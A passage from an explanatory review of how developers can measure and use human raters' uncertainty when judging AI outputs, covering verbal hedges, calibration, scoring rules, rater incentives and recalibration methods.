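Raters' hedges may also reflect politeness more than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues report that people hedge more when they address someone of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. A paid rater who writes "I think B might be slightly better" to a client may be entirely sure that it is. Grammar also affects how people interpret expressions of uncertainty. Belem and colleagues cite research in which people took "I am almost certain" to be about the speaker's knowledge, and "I believe it is almost certain" to be about chance in the world.

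### Whether people judge better in words or numbers

People generally prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's in numbers. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where misunderstandings can cause serious harm, speakers tend to prefer giving numbers too. These preferences don't show which format leads to better judgements.

People seem to combine forecasts differently when they are given in words rather than numbers. *Combining Probability Forecasts*, by Mislavsky and Gaertig, reports eight studies with 7,334 participants in total. People usually averaged advisers' numerical forecasts, but when two advisers both called an event "likely", they tended to conclude that it was "very likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) describes the same pattern for low probabilities, where two forecasts of "rather unlikely" led people towards "quite unlikely",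 but two forecasts of 30–39% left them at 30–39%.

Whether two advisers' forecasts should be averaged or treated as reinforcing each other depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose each adviser gives a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3, to an event that would otherwise be a coin toss. If their evidence is entirely separate, the odds multiply to 49 to 9, which is 84%, so "very likely" is right. If both read the same news article, the answer is still 70%. People who average numerical forecasts therefore miss the extra support that independent evidence provides, while people who combine two forecasts of "likely" into "very likely" may count the same evidence twice.

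Two raters who compare the same pair of chatbot answers have mostly the same evidence, so averaging their views is usually safer. This is a reason to prefer numbers whenever a person has to combine the views. But if one rater is a pharmacist and the other looked up the dose, their agreement should count for more than either view alone.

### Turning phrases into numbers

The simplest way to convert phrases into numbers is to give each phrase one value. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), annotators answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each category that an image might belong to. One of the paper's methods counts "Yes" as 1 and "Unsure" as 0.5, so an annotator who answers "Yes" to truck and "Unsure" to automobile produces a soft label of 67% truck and 33% automobile. The researchers chose the value 0.5, and the annotator may have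 meant something different.

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) shows how much such a choice can matter. The study used a well-known set of bird pictures whose annotators had described 28 features, such as wing colour and beak shape, and marked each description "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Its models first predict a bird's features and then use them to identify the species, so a person can improve the final answer by correcting a feature.

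The models needed a probability for each correction, so the researchers tried several values for "probably". The value they chose affected how often the models identified the right species, sometimes dramatically. These models had trained on labels that expressed no uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels made them better at handling uncertain corrections.

"Probably" also doesn't show which options the annotator was unsure about. Someone may be certain that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether to call it dagger-like or pointed. The right label might be 70% dagger-like, 30% pointed and 0% for everything else. When the researchers instead spread the uncertainty over all the beak shapes, the corrections became considerably less useful. To remove the ambiguity, they built a new form on which people mark the plausible options and drag a bar to give each a numerical probability.

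A table of values works even less well for free sentences, because raters will use expressions that aren't in it and many sentences contain several. When a sentence contains several, Duan and colleagues average their values, citing Budescu and Wallsten's finding that readers do roughly the same. Averaging fails on a sentence like "Probably A, though I could be wrong". "Probably" refers to A being better and "could" refers to A being worse, so their average has no clear meaning.

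### Ranking whole sentences

*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) converts whole sentences instead. Radiologists hedge often and deliberately. The paper uses 2,066 findings that radiologists expressed with some doubt, from 1,473 chest X-ray reports. The most common hedge was "or", as in "pneumonia or fluid", which few people would think to put on a list of uncertain phrases. Context also mattered, since "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" express different degrees of certainty.

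The conversion has three steps:

1. Four language models compare sentences containing the 42 most common hedges, two at a time, and pick the one that sounds more certain. A rating system from competitive gaming turns 8,610 comparisons by each model into a ranking of the hedges.
2. The language models compare each new sentence with sentences from the ranking until its position settles.
3. A formula turns the position into a probability. It has the same S-shape as the Bradley-Terry formula, and two radiologists fixed its scale by judging examples of the lowest and highest phrases, "less likely" (17%) and "most likely" (84%).

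Six doctors checked the ranking on 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with it 78% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual agreement ranged from 66% for a general practitioner to 86% for an internist. Converting a sentence cost about 4.5 cents.

This method avoids asking anyone what "may represent" means as a percentage, which radiologists had disagreed about widely in earlier studies. But the doctors checked only the order, and the percentages depend on two radiologists' readings of two phrases. Nobody compared these percentages with how often the patients had the condition. The method also assumes that a phrase means the same thing whoever wrote it, so Ana and Ben would still get the same probability for the same sentence.

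### Language models as readers

A developer with a million comments would almost certainly use a language model to convert their expressions of uncertainty to probabilities. Belem and colleagues gave ten models from 2024 the same test they had given people. Seven of the models matched a randomly chosen person's answer more often than another person did. The best, Google's Gemini, matched 25.4% of the time. Always giving the most common human answer would have matched 27.6% of the time. These models had therefore learned the average meaning of the expressions well, although they can't tell from one phrase who wrote it.

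The results were worse when the models knew whether a statement was true. The researchers repeated the test with facts such as "New York is known as the Big Apple" and falsehoods such as "New York is known as the Big Orange". The task was still to report what the speaker believed, so the truth should have made no difference. But the six best models rated the same expressions an average of 7 points lower when the statement was false. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" and about 6 for "uncertain". It was much smaller for people.

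This bias is especially harmful in rating work. Suppose a pharmacist writes "B is probably right" and the model doing the conversion wrongly rates A as more likely. The model will tend to record the pharmacist as less confident than they were. This would weaken the feedback when the rater has knowledge that the model lacks, which is when developers need human raters most.

A partial remedy is to hide the content. Rabaey and colleagues replaced each medical finding with a placeholder before their models compared the sentences, so that opinions about pneumonia couldn't affect the result. Software could likewise replace the names of the answers and the disputed fact in a rater's comment. But the model then can't adjust for severity or base rates.

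Newer models still interpret expressions of uncertainty differently from people, even when there is no accompanying statement to influence their answers. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what number each of 11 expressions stood for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

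The models' values were also more symmetrical, with "likely" and "unlikely" adding up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. Given the statement "B is unlikely to be better", a model will therefore tend to assign B a higher chance than a human reader would. The difference may have been about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat that as only suggestive. The human studies are decades old, so some of the gap could reflect changes in how people use the words.

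Small, cheap models, which are the most tempting for a large conversion job, did much worse on a consistency test. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then separately asked what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average and GPT-5.4 nano's by 26.8, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier, but it sometimes led to strange errors, such as GPT-5.4 nano giving "impossible" a 90% chance in one trial.

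### A small model trained for the conversion

A small model can do better if developers train it only for this task. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models answer factual questions at five levels of confidence. Online workers then scored how confident 10,000 of these sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, with five scores per sentence. The researchers trained a small converter on some of the scores and tested it on others.

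The converter's mean squared error was 51, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5's was 183 with one prompt and 278 with another, or about 14 and 17 points. The converter took just over a second to do a job that took GPT-5 more than ten minutes.

The comparison favors the converter, though. Tao and colleagues kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 human scores. For each confidence level, they discarded every score more than one standard deviation from the average among workers who had followed the instructions carefully. Some of the discarded scores were careless, but others probably came from people who read the sentence differently. The converter learned from scores in the same narrow bands it was tested on, while GPT-5 had never seen them. Language models also wrote all the sentences, and tired raters' comments are likely to be shorter and messier.

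Developers should also avoid interpreting raters' hedges with values fitted to a model's own use of them. Duan and colleagues calculated such values for GPT-4o from how often its answers were right. On a set of science questions, the value for "very likely" was 36%, compared with 85% in their table of human readings. The 36% is useful for interpreting GPT-4o's answers but would badly understate the confidence of a rater who wrote "very likely".

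### Training on raters' own words

No published study appears to have asked raters of AI outputs to describe their own doubt in free text and then trained a model on those descriptions. Nearly all the evidence above concerns how people or models interpret uncertain phrases, and most of it uses sentences written by researchers or language models. It shows little about which words raters would choose, or whether they would mention their doubts at all.

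The closest practice is in radiology, where developers have trained models on labels taken from doctors' free text. Software usually reduces each finding to positive, negative or uncertain. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) lists the usual ways of handling uncertain findings: leave them out, count them all as positive or all as negative, let a model trained on the other labels decide, or treat "uncertain" as a third answer to predict. None of these methods keeps the difference between "probably" and "cannot exclude". Rabaey and colleagues' probabilities do keep it, but the researchers leave training an image classifier on those probabilities to future work.

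Researchers have also used written reasons to estimate how a large crowd would divide, rather than to measure the writer's doubt. In *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024), a language model makes this estimate from a few annotators' explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. A follow-up, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), found that explanations written by a language model work about as well as human ones. If so, much of the useful information must come from the sentences and the model's general knowledge, not from anything personal in the annotator's reason.

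Inferring doubt from the wording of an explanation is also risky because raters have writing habits. A rater who begins every explanation with "It seems" may be no less sure than one who never does. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to imitate the labels and explanations of individual annotators. A separate language model then tried to identify which of four annotators each imitation was based on. It did only moderately better than chance on one dataset, but the annotators' habits were easier to recognise on another.

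Percentages and free comments could be compared directly by having raters give both on the same items, then training a reward model on each. The test would need enough comments per rater to distinguish habitual hedging from real doubt. In the meantime, the most useful parts of a comment may be those that don't need to be converted into a number. A comment such as "I don't know this field" is a reason to send the item to someone who does, whatever percentage the rater would have given.

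## Whether raters' stated confidence is accurate

Raters' confidence, in words or in numbers, helps a developer only if it tracks how often they are right. Checking this takes items with known answers, such as pairs of chatbot answers in which only one gives the correct dose of a medicine. Suppose Carla and Deepak each judge 200 such pairs, and each picks the right answer 150 times:

| Rater | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share correct |
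|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 75% | 200 | 75% |
| Deepak | 90% | 100 | 60% |
| Deepak | 100% | 100 | 90% |

Carla is perfectly calibrated, because she is right as often as she says. Deepak is overconfident, because his average confidence is 95% but only 75% of his answers are correct. Researchers often use the expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over all the answers. Deepak's gaps are 30 and 10 points, so his error is 0.20.

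A rater shows discrimination by giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Deepak does this to some extent, but Carla doesn't, because she gives every answer 75%. His numbers are more useful than hers even though they are wrong, because a developer who knows his record can read his 90% as 60% and his 100% as 90%. The developer can't tell from Carla's numbers which of her answers were guesses.

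### Overconfidence and trick questions

Most evidence that people are overconfident comes from quizzes with questions such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. People choose an answer and then state their confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compiled results from 130 groups of people. For 95 of these groups, researchers picked the questions themselves or didn't explain how they chose them. Average confidence was 73%, but only 64% of the answers were correct. For the other 35 groups, researchers drew the questions at random from a defined set, such as all countries. Average confidence was again 73%, and 72% of the answers were correct.

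This is probably because quiz writers prefer surprising facts. Someone who assumes that the more famous of two cities is larger will usually be right, but a quiz is more likely to include the exceptions.

Rating chatbot answers to a random sample of users' requests is like taking the random quizzes. If a developer instead chose pairs of answers because one contains a convincing mistake, the task is more like the handpicked quizzes, and raters will probably be overconfident.

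*Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* shows that whether people are overconfident depends on more than difficulty. Its 59 participants answered ten general-knowledge questions and three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They got 66% of the questions and 62% of the puzzles right. On average, they overestimated their score on the puzzles, guessing 2.41 out of three when it was 1.86, and underestimated their score on the questions, guessing 5.92 out of ten when it was 6.64. A fluent but false chatbot answer is probably more like the puzzles.

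Practice with feedback seems to make people's stated confidence more accurate. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, there is some evidence that weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players show little or no overconfidence. They all regularly find out whether they were right. Raters who never learn which of their judgements were wrong don't get this chance to adjust their confidence.

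### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and in early studies the switch came when people answered about 75% of questions correctly. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found the same effect among nurses in a realistic simulation. The nurses were also worse at telling their right judgements from their wrong ones in difficult cases. For a developer, this is a bigger problem than over- or underconfidence, because it can't be corrected later.

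Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is real. On the randomly drawn quizzes, Juslin and colleagues found a trend that predicts 12 points of overconfidence where people get half the answers right and 14 points of underconfidence where they get all of them right. They argue that statistical artefacts cause most of this trend.

The ends of the scale create one artefact. People who are right half the time can't state less than 50%, so any slip or quirk in how they use the scale makes them look overconfident. Similarly, people who are always right can't state more than 100%, so any slip makes them look underconfident.

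Luck has a similar effect. Suppose Carla, who has a 75% chance of being right on every question and always says so, takes two tests of 20 questions. She gets 13 right on the first and 17 on the second, so she looks overconfident by 10 points and then underconfident by 10, although her stated confidence was correct both times. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* proves that perfectly calibrated people will almost always show a hard-easy effect across tests, as will people whose stated confidence has nothing to do with the questions. Finding the effect therefore reveals little about the person. The effect of luck shrinks as tests get longer. With 2,000 questions, it would typically move Carla's score by about one point instead of ten.

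Confidence and accuracy are also imperfectly correlated, so on the questions that people most often get wrong, their confidence will usually be closer to average than their accuracy is. Juslin and colleagues accept that this pattern may be real but doubt that it shows a bias in how people think.

When they corrected their own data for the scale ends and for luck, the trend shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. The corrected trend predicted 3 points of overconfidence at 50% correct and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up. The margin of error is wide enough to include a trend three quarters as steep as the original, so the result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect.

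Critics had argued that people were less overconfident on random quizzes only because the questions were easier. Juslin and colleagues tested this by comparing handpicked and random quizzes of equal difficulty, on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points with handpicked questions and 5 with random ones. The way questions are chosen therefore affects overconfidence apart from difficulty, although people were still somewhat overconfident on the harder random quizzes.

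Developers can avoid being misled by luck by splitting each rater's answers into two halves, using one to measure how hard a type of item is and the other to measure overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues borrowed this method from Klayman and colleagues.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Raters may also misreport their confidence on purpose, for example to look competent. A developer can discourage this by paying them according to a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. If a rater states a probability p of being right, the loss is (1 − p)² when they are right and p² when they are wrong.

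Suppose a rater believes that their answer has a 70% chance of being right. If they say so, they expect to lose 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100%, they lose nothing when they are right and 1 when they are wrong, so they expect to lose 0.30. In general, a rater who believes q and states p expects to lose:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The rater can't control the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if the rater states their true belief.

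If the loss were the plain distance between stated confidence and the outcome, instead of its square, raters could reduce their expected loss by exaggerating. A rater who is 70% confident would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

The Brier score has weaknesses as an incentive. If the developer pays $1 minus the loss, a rater who is 70% sure earns an average of 79 cents by saying 70% and 78 cents by saying 80%, so overstating a little loses the rater only a cent. Cautious raters may also understate their confidence, because saying 50% guarantees 75 cents, whereas saying 70% earns 91 cents if the answer is right and 51 if it is wrong.

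Average loss combines calibration and discrimination, so a developer shouldn't use it alone to choose between raters. Carla looks better than Deepak because her average loss is 0.19 and his is 0.22. But his loss falls to 0.17 once the developer replaces each percentage he states with how often he is right when he states it.

### Preferences without an answer key

All of these measures require knowing which answers were right. This is straightforward when raters check a dose or a sum. But two careful raters can disagree about which of two poems is better without either being wrong.

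Scoring raters against the majority's choice can make accurate raters look underconfident. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and a rater who knows this states 70% confidence in A. The majority always chooses A, so over many such pairs the rater seems to be right every time but only 70% confident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with a small classifier that sorts artificial data points. The points form three clusters, and for one of them the researchers assumed that people would split 70 to 30 between two labels. A standard correction fitted to the majority labels cut the calibration error against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the error against labels drawn from the full range of opinion rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

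The rating form has to specify what the confidence is about, because that determines how a developer can check it. A developer can check answers to "How likely is it that most users would prefer A?" by asking more users, but can check answers to "How sure are you that you prefer A?" only against the same rater's later choices.

An expert's verdict can also serve as the answer key, but experts have preferences too. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how many of a rater's answers an expert would have to check to tell whether the rater was careful. In their model, a rater either judges an item carefully or picks at random. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal check would need between 100 and 500 answers per rater, because most pairs were close calls. If each rater produces 1,000 answers a week, experts would have to check 10% to 50% of a week's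 answers, so the developer might as well have them do the rating.

### Agreement with other raters

The easiest substitute for checking raters against known correct answers is to compare them with one another. Suppose ten raters compare two answers about a child's medicine. Eight choose A because it sounds more careful, while two pharmacists choose B because A's dose is wrong. Each pharmacist agrees with one of the nine other raters, and everyone else agrees with seven. If the developer pays or weights raters by agreement, the pharmacists are penalized for being right and have a reason to guess what the others will say on later items.

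The size of a majority is also a poor guide to the chance that it is right. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) examined 39 datasets in which several people had labelled each item, and found that the majority's share of the vote was generally lower than the probability that it was right. If ten raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a 7–3 vote is right about 97% of the time. Statistical methods that estimate each rater's reliability, such as the Dawid-Skene model from 1979, gave probabilities that were too high. One likely reason is that these methods assume raters' mistakes are independent, but raters often make the same ones.

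Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward knowledgeable minorities. Raters give their own answer and predict what share of the others will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric mean of its predicted shares. Raters also earn a reward for accurate predictions.

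In the medicine example, the pharmacists might expect 15% of raters to choose B, since they know others could miss the error. The other eight raters might expect only 5%. The geometric mean of the predictions is then about 6%, but 20% choose B. The pharmacists therefore score ln(0.20/0.06), or about 1.2, while those who chose A score slightly below zero. With enough raters who share the same background assumptions, answering honestly is each person's best strategy as long as the others also answer honestly.

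The method gives high scores to minorities that are larger than expected, whether or not they are right. If 20% of raters believed a false rumour about the medicine and nobody expected more than 6% to believe it, those raters would get the same high score. The method also needs many raters per item, but developers often have only one or two.

### Paying raters to skip

Shah and Zhou, in *Double or Nothing* (2015), let raters skip any item instead of asking them to state their confidence as a number. The developer mixes in a few items with known answers and uses them to set each rater's pay. To get answers only from raters who are more than 80% sure, the developer multiplies the pay by 1.25 for each of these items that a rater gets right. Skipping one leaves the pay unchanged, and a wrong answer to any of them reduces it to the minimum, which may be zero.

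A rater who is 90% sure expects answering to multiply their pay by 1.125, so answering is worthwhile, while one who is 70% sure expects a multiplier of 0.875 and does better to skip. Shah and Zhou prove that only this kind of multiplying rule can encourage honest skipping while paying no more than the minimum to someone who gets every attempted test item wrong. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 combinations of worker and task, error rates fell significantly and costs did not rise.

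Under this scheme, raters who are right but in the minority do well only if the answer key is correct. If the developer took the key from a majority vote, a pharmacist could lose their whole bonus on one item like the medicine question. The scheme is therefore much better suited to questions of fact than to questions of taste.

### Repeated items and pay for consistency

Liu and colleagues propose that the developer show each rater some items twice and count how often the rater gives the same answer, to estimate how often the rater works carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues also repeat items, but to find missing preferences.

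Checking raters against their own earlier choices, rather than an expert's, helps most on close calls. Suppose every pair divides people 70 to 30. A fully careful rater would agree with a careful expert 58% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of the items would agree 56.4% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 10,000 comparisons with the expert. If careful raters repeat their own choices 95% of the time, the rater who guesses would do so 86% of the time, and about 100 repeated items would be enough to tell them apart.

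This depends on careful raters being highly consistent. If the 68% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is normal for careful raters, the figures become 68% and 64.4%, and the developer would need about 1,900 repeats. Repeating items within the same session would increase consistency, but partly because raters would remember their earlier choices.

Scoring raters on consistency doesn't penalise a minority, because each rater's score doesn't depend on anyone else's answers. The pharmacists score perfectly if they choose B both times, but so does a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either. The model doesn't detect this because it is based on the assumption that careless raters choose at random.

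Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to turn the results into pay. A developer can offer a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold, or pay raters in proportion to their consistency. They prove that proportional pay approaches the ideal outcome faster than a bonus as the number of repeats grows. Raising the number of repeats from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall from that ideal to about a quarter of its size with proportional pay, and to a little under half with a bonus. A bonus mainly motivates raters who are close to the threshold, while proportional pay gives everyone a reason to take more care. These are theoretical results about effort, and neither payment directly rewards raters for stating their confidence accurately.

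### Recalibrating each rater

A developer can also correct raters' confidence afterwards, without changing their incentives. Stiennon and colleagues did this with thresholds based on reference answers from researchers. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses only agreement among raters. In one of its datasets, raters sorted 3,221 tweets into four categories, such as pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers convert a 5 to 100%, a 4 to 90%, and so on down to 60% for a 1.

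Suppose a rater labels a tweet "anti-vaccine" with a confidence of 3, which converts to 80%. The method then works as follows:

1. It combines the 80% with a starting assumption that each of the four categories is equally likely. This gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 3), or 57%.
2. It looks up the rater's record at this level of confidence. The hit rate h is how often the rater chose this label on shared items where at least one other person did. The false-alarm rate f is how often the rater chose it where nobody else did.
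3. It updates the 57% with that record, using Bayes' rule:

$$P = \frac{h \times 0.57}{h \times 0.57 + f \times 0.43}$$

4. It gives the remaining probability to the rater's second-choice label, or spreads it over the other categories if there isn't one.
5. It averages the results from all the raters who labelled the tweet.

With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method changes the rater's 80% confidence to 92%. With rates of 60% and 30%, the 80% becomes 73%. If there are fewer than three relevant items, the method keeps the earlier confidence figure.

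The first step is questionable because a rater who says 80% has presumably already considered that there are four options, so the method counts this twice. With ten categories, it would reduce 80% to 31% before using the rater's record. The formulas also can't correct the most overconfident raters, those who always mark 5, because a confidence of 100% stays at 100% however often others disagree.

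Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on the resulting soft labels and scored them with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight. On the vaccine tweets, classifiers trained with uncorrected confidence and second choices scored 74.5, and recalibration raised this to 75.2. On 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 claims, which had ten categories, recalibration lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4 and raised the calibration error from 0.096 to 0.118. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of categories and confidence levels, which left too few shared items to estimate each rater's reliability. The double counting in the first step, which is worse with ten categories, may also have contributed. Scores varied a lot between test runs, so neither difference in macro-F1 is very reliable.

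Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, tried the same recalibration on about 2,100 pairs of false claims and social media posts. Six students judged whether each post repeated the claim. At most two of them labelled any post, and most posts had only one rater. Recalibration gave the lowest accuracy of any method they tested:

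| Training labels | Macro-F1, BERT-type model | Macro-F1, Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels from stated confidence | 0.691 | 0.730 |
| The same, after recalibration | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Soft labels, with raters weighted by reliability | 0.740 | 0.756 |

The researchers had expected this because the method needs many raters per item. When only two people label an item, a disagreement counts against both, including the one who was right. If a rater has only three relevant items and no hits, their hit rate is zero, and the formula then gives the label they chose a probability of zero.

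The reliability weights in the last row came from Cook and colleagues' framework, EffiARA, which gives each rater a single weight based on how often they agree with others and with their own answers two weeks later. One weight per rater takes far less data to estimate than a separate record for each label and confidence level. The gain over ordinary training on single labels was statistically significant for the BERT-type model but not for Llama.

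This kind of recalibration also assumes that raters who agree with others are reliable. In the medicine example, it would lower the pharmacists' confidence and raise everyone else's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable when poor raters agree with one another.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Confidence could also help combine several raters' judgments of the same item into one answer. If raters make independent mistakes, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. A rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first rater therefore outvotes three of the second, who have a combined weight of 1.22.

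Weighting votes by stated confidence goes wrong if the confident rater is overconfident. If their 80% should have been 60%, all four votes should count equally. The three raters who agree are then right 69% of the time, but the weighted vote goes against them.

Raters may also be overconfident when they share a common misconception. *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge* reports that in many experiments, people are more confident in answers that most others share, even when those answers are wrong. The eight raters who chose the wrong dose may therefore be more confident than usual, in which case weighting votes by confidence would increase their majority.

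*Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-Reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama and colleagues, 2013) extends the Dawid-Skene model to infer the true labels and each worker's use of the confidence scale together. This accounts for differences in what workers mean by the confidence they report. In tests where real crowdworkers labeled images and answered yes-or-no questions, including confidence could make the combined answers more accurate.

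In *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017), Li and Varshney analysed a system that splits a classification task into yes-or-no questions, which workers may skip. Also asking workers how confident they were brought no further improvement. Li and Varshney recommend offering the option to skip without the confidence question.

The two results are compatible. Oyama and colleagues learned how each worker used the confidence scale, while Li and Varshney's result concerns one voting rule, with workers who had already skipped the questions they couldn't answer. Skipping separates guesses from real answers, and that distinction may be most of the useful information in confidence ratings.

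Wu and colleagues also compared a plain majority vote with one weighted by confidence. Classifiers trained on the weighted votes scored higher than those trained on the plain votes, with 73.1 versus 70.2 on the vaccine tweets and 69.0 versus 67.1 on the debunking articles. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties. The plain vote chose at random when raters were evenly divided, which must have happened often with so few raters per item.

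### Judges' probabilities in AI debates

Some of the best data on confidence in judgements of AI outputs comes from experiments on debate, in which two people or AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do states how probable each answer is. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. The experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can check the judges' probabilities.

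In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read in full. They were best calibrated after debates between people, with an expected calibration error of 0.11 for their final decisions. But they were overconfident in every setting when they stated 90–100% confidence. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident with human consultants.

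AI debates had the lowest calibration error when the calculation included every turn, not just the final decisions. This seems to be because judges often stayed between 50% and 60% confidence, where they were well calibrated. Like Carla, they were accurate about their own uncertainty, but their ratings didn't help much in telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared 21 judges, whom the researchers had selected for agreeing with others and explaining their decisions well. Accuracy and Brier scores varied less between judges in debates than in consultancies. Nearly all of the difference came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer, because some judges resisted them much better than others. A developer who relies on a few raters to catch persuasive errors may therefore get raters who miss them, even after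 careful selection.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges gave their confidence before and after hearing from the AI systems. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, where they became significantly overconfident at the high end of the scale. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges started out slightly worse than that baseline, and only those who heard a debate ended up better. Ordinary rating is often closer to consultancy, because a rater who scores a single chatbot answer reads one confident case for it and no reply.

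## Whether comparisons are more definite than scores

A rater who scores one answer has nothing beside it to judge it against, while a rater who compares two answers does. This difference is the main support for the claim in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that relative feedback is generally more definite, meaning that its uncertainty and context are better known. The framework doesn't argue for the claim step by step, but the reasoning behind it is probably something like this:

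1. A comparison supplies its own reference point, which is the other item.
2. It therefore depends less on each rater's private scale.
3. It offers fewer options than a score, so raters make fewer errors.
4. Its uncertainty is therefore better known.

Experiments give a fair amount of support to the first three steps. The fourth doesn't follow from them.

### The other item as a reference point

When a rater says "A is better than B", the standard is B. A score of 5 out of 7 also depends on a standard, but only the rater knows what it is. The statistical model in *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose value it estimates from the data.

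Raters don't have to compare two items to benefit from seeing both. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations in three formats. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked its errors, which the researchers converted into a score. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only said which of two translations was better, and by how much. The same three translators judged each translation in every format. The table shows how far they agreed on which translation was better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

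| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Choosing the better of two translations produced barely more agreement than scoring translations separately. Marking errors with the translations side by side produced the most agreement, although translators still assessed each translation on its own. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together.

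Part of this gain may have another cause, because the translators' consistency also rose, from 27% to 47%, for translations they never saw side by side. They did the separate marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Still, the results suggest that developers can get much of the benefit of a visible reference point by showing raters two answers together and asking for a score for each.

### Leniency and the private scale

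Some raters give higher scores than others for the same quality. A simple model treats each score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{leniency} + \text{noise}$$

In this model, a score depends on the item's quality, the rater's leniency, and noise that changes with every judgement. Reliability researchers use the model widely. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* to measure how well 12 graduate students agreed when they scored the same 150 items on three different scales.

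Suppose that A is truly one point better than B. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1.5. If one rater scores both items, the rater's leniency raises or lowers both scores equally and cancels out. Only the noise in the two scores is left, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. If two raters score one item each, their leniency stays in the difference, whose standard deviation rises to √(2 × 1² + 2 × 1.5²), or 2.55. The chance that A gets the higher score is then:

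$$\text{one rater: } \Phi\left(\frac{1}{1.41}\right) = 76\% \qquad \text{two raters: } \Phi\left(\frac{1}{2.55}\right) = 65\%$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. Averaging more scores helps in both cases. If five raters all score both items, A's average score is higher than B's 94% of the time. If five raters score A and five others score B, A's average is higher 81% of the time.

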